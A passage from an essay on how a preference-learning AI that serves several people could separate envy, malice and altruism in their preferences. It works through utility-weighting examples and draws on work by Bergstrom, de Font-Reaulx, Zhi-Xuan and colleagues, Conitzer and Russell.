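Suppose Bob has far more money than Alice, and the machine can give 13 pounds to her or 10 to him. For simplicity, it counts a pound of each person's own money as 1, and it adds Bob's utility to Alice's after deleting her envy. If Alice then values each pound Bob gets at 9p or 20p, his 10 pounds count as 10.9 or 12 in total, so Alice gets the money. If she values each at 50p or 71p, they count as 15 or 17.1, so Bob gets it. When Alice has more than Bob, her pride (a liking for being ahead) merges with altruism in the same way that envy does when she has less.

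The machine could instead raise the overall weight Alice puts on Bob's money to zero wherever it is negative. Alice's choices reveal whether that weight is negative, so the rule is well defined. But it removes ill will only where ill will outweighs goodwill, so it would leave all four versions of Alice unchanged, including the most envious one. It also treats malice and a justified complaint alike.

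*On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) offers a different way to identify which preferences are really Alice's. It defines a person's core preferences as those she reveals when the other person is indifferent between the options. If Bob doesn't mind which of two restaurants they go to, Alice's choice shows which one she wants for herself. This works if she makes the same choice in such cases whatever Bob's other preferences are. However, core preferences don't settle how much envy to delete, because all four versions of Alice want more money for themselves when Bob's payoff is fixed. They also don't match Dworkin's category, because if Alice cares what colour Bob's fence is and Bob doesn't, her wish is a core preference even though it is about something of his.

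### Caring about Bob's welfare or his utility

So far, Alice has cared about Bob's own welfare. She might instead care about his utility, which includes his care for her. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when such interdependent utilities have a unique solution and which systems lead to the same preferences. With two people, the system is

$$U_A = a + w_A U_B, \qquad U_B = b + w_B U_A$$

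Putting Bob's utility into Alice's gives $U_A = a + w_A b + w_A w_B U_A$, and solving for $U_A$ gives

$$U_A = \frac{a + w_A b}{1 - w_A w_B}$$

Similarly, $U_B = (b + w_B a)/(1 - w_A w_B)$. With positive weights, this makes sense only if $w_A w_B$ is below 1. Otherwise each round of caring about the other's caring adds at least as much as the last, and the total never converges.

Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which option is best, so Alice makes the same choices as someone who cares only about Bob's welfare, with the same weight $w_A$. As before, noise in her choices doesn't help an observer who doesn't know how noisy they are.

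A machine that serves only Alice and Bob doesn't need to know whether they care about each other's welfare or each other's utility, because the difference only scales both their utilities by the same factor. The difference matters if the machine also serves Carla, who cares only about her own welfare and whom neither Alice nor Bob cares about. Suppose Alice and Bob each give the other a weight of 0.5. If they care about each other's welfare, the machine maximises $1.5a + 1.5b + c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the welfare of Alice, Bob and Carla. If they care about each other's utility, it maximises $2a + 2b + c$. Given a choice between 10 units of welfare for Alice and 18 for Carla, it chooses Carla in the first case and Alice in the second. A machine that counted only personal preferences would avoid this problem because it would maximise $a + b + c$ in both cases.

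Someone who cares about another person's utility can also take on that person's spite. Suppose Bob is selfish except for a weight of −0.5 on Carla's welfare, and Alice puts a weight of 0.5 on Bob's utility. Alice's utility is then $a + 0.5b - 0.25c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the welfare of Alice, Bob and Carla. She would give up some of her own welfare to make Carla worse off, even though she has nothing against Carla and only wants Bob to have what he wants.

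Dziewulski and Woźny raise the further difficulty that many utility scales can describe Bob's preferences equally well. Suppose Alice adds half of Bob's utility to her own payoff and chooses between two options. The first gives her 10 and Bob a utility of 1, and the second gives her 8 and Bob a utility of 9. She prefers the second, by 12.5 to 10.5. If we replace Bob's utilities with their square roots, 1 and 3, he ranks the options as before, but Alice now prefers the first, by 10.5 to 9.5. So the claim that Alice cares about Bob's utility has no definite meaning until we choose a scale.

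### Reasons, reflection and open choice

Choices between outcomes may not reveal the split, so a machine might ask people for their reasons. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that utility functions record that we value something but not why. He proposes that machines model how a person's values depend on one another. In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. The value of an outcome is then its worth in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things she values.

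Suppose Alice wants Bob to be refused a promotion. She may hope to get the job herself, believe that he cheated, or simply want him to fail. If she learns that the job will go to Carla in any case and that Bob didn't cheat, ambition and fairness no longer give her a reason to want him refused, but malice still does. A machine could ask for her reasons or watch what she does when the facts change. But people who act out of malice may well say that they care about fairness, so the machine should check their stated reasons against what they do. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should act on a preference that depends on a false belief.

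A machine could also rely on people's reflective judgement. If Alice decides, on reflection, that she doesn't want her envy to influence anything, the machine can ignore it on her authority, much as Harsanyi would side with a drug addict who has carefully decided to quit. He admits that nobody can directly observe what a person would want if she were better informed, and suggests inferring it from her other preferences and from what knowledgeable people want. But some people will still be malicious after reflection, so Harsanyi had to exclude malicious preferences separately.

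In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether AI systems should add up learned preferences at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that expected utility theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable. They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role, and that the system follow those standards. For example, a machine that decides whom a hospital treats first could go by medical urgency, without needing to know how patients feel about each other.

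I think Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that choice data can't show which preferences deserve weight. Their alternative works best where a role has standards that most people accept, as in a hospital. A household assistant that divides its time between Alice and Bob has few such standards, and Alice's envy may affect what she asks for in the negotiation. They present their paper as a research agenda and don't claim to prove any one thesis decisively.

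If the split is a normative choice, the machine's builders can at least make it openly. Conitzer and colleagues want to use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual views into a collective decision, to decide whose input counts and how to combine it. They don't expect this to be neutral. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. The result of a vote on whether altruism should count could therefore depend on the voting rule as well as on people's views. But Alice and Bob could see the rule and object to it, which they can't do if a programmer has quietly treated one of the four descriptions of Alice as the true one.

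### Acting before anyone has settled the split

A machine sometimes doesn't need to know the split. In the four descriptions of Alice, once the machine has deleted her envy and added Bob's utility, a pound for Bob counts between 1.09 and 1.71 times as much as a pound for her. If the machine can give 10 pounds to either of them, it should choose Bob under every description. If it can give 18 pounds to Alice or 10 to Bob, it should choose Alice under every description, because 10 pounds for Bob count at most as much as 17.1 pounds for her. If it can give 13 pounds to Alice or 10 to Bob, the choice depends on which description it uses.

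This applies to a machine that has already decided to delete envy and keep altruism. If it is also unsure whether altruism should count, the range has to include a weight of 1, but both recommendations still hold as long as the machine breaks the tie at 10 pounds in Bob's favour. With 9 pounds for Alice and 10 for Bob, it wouldn't need a tie-break.

When the readings disagree, the machine can ask. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell said that a machine that knows it has only partial knowledge of what someone wants will check with her before acting. But if a machine that serves both Alice and Bob asks Alice whether Bob should get the money, her answer will contain the same mixture of altruism and envy the machine was trying to separate. It would do better to ask both of them how they want it to handle such cases in general, before either knows who will gain.

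Russell also points out in his slides that a machine needn't know how much people value something if it leaves that thing unchanged. He thinks leaving things alone is usually good, because the world already roughly reflects what people want. This is less reassuring when the machine serves people with unequal power, since the world reflects some people's wants more than others'. And if the machine keeps the money because it can't decide, neither Alice nor Bob benefits.

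Limits on what a machine may do to people don't depend on the split. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes Russell as saying that your right to life trumps someone else's religious belief that requires killing you, which puts an upper bound on the weight of such beliefs. A machine can respect this limit without determining whether Alice wants to harm Bob out of malice, envy or conviction, but the limit doesn't settle who should get the 13 pounds.
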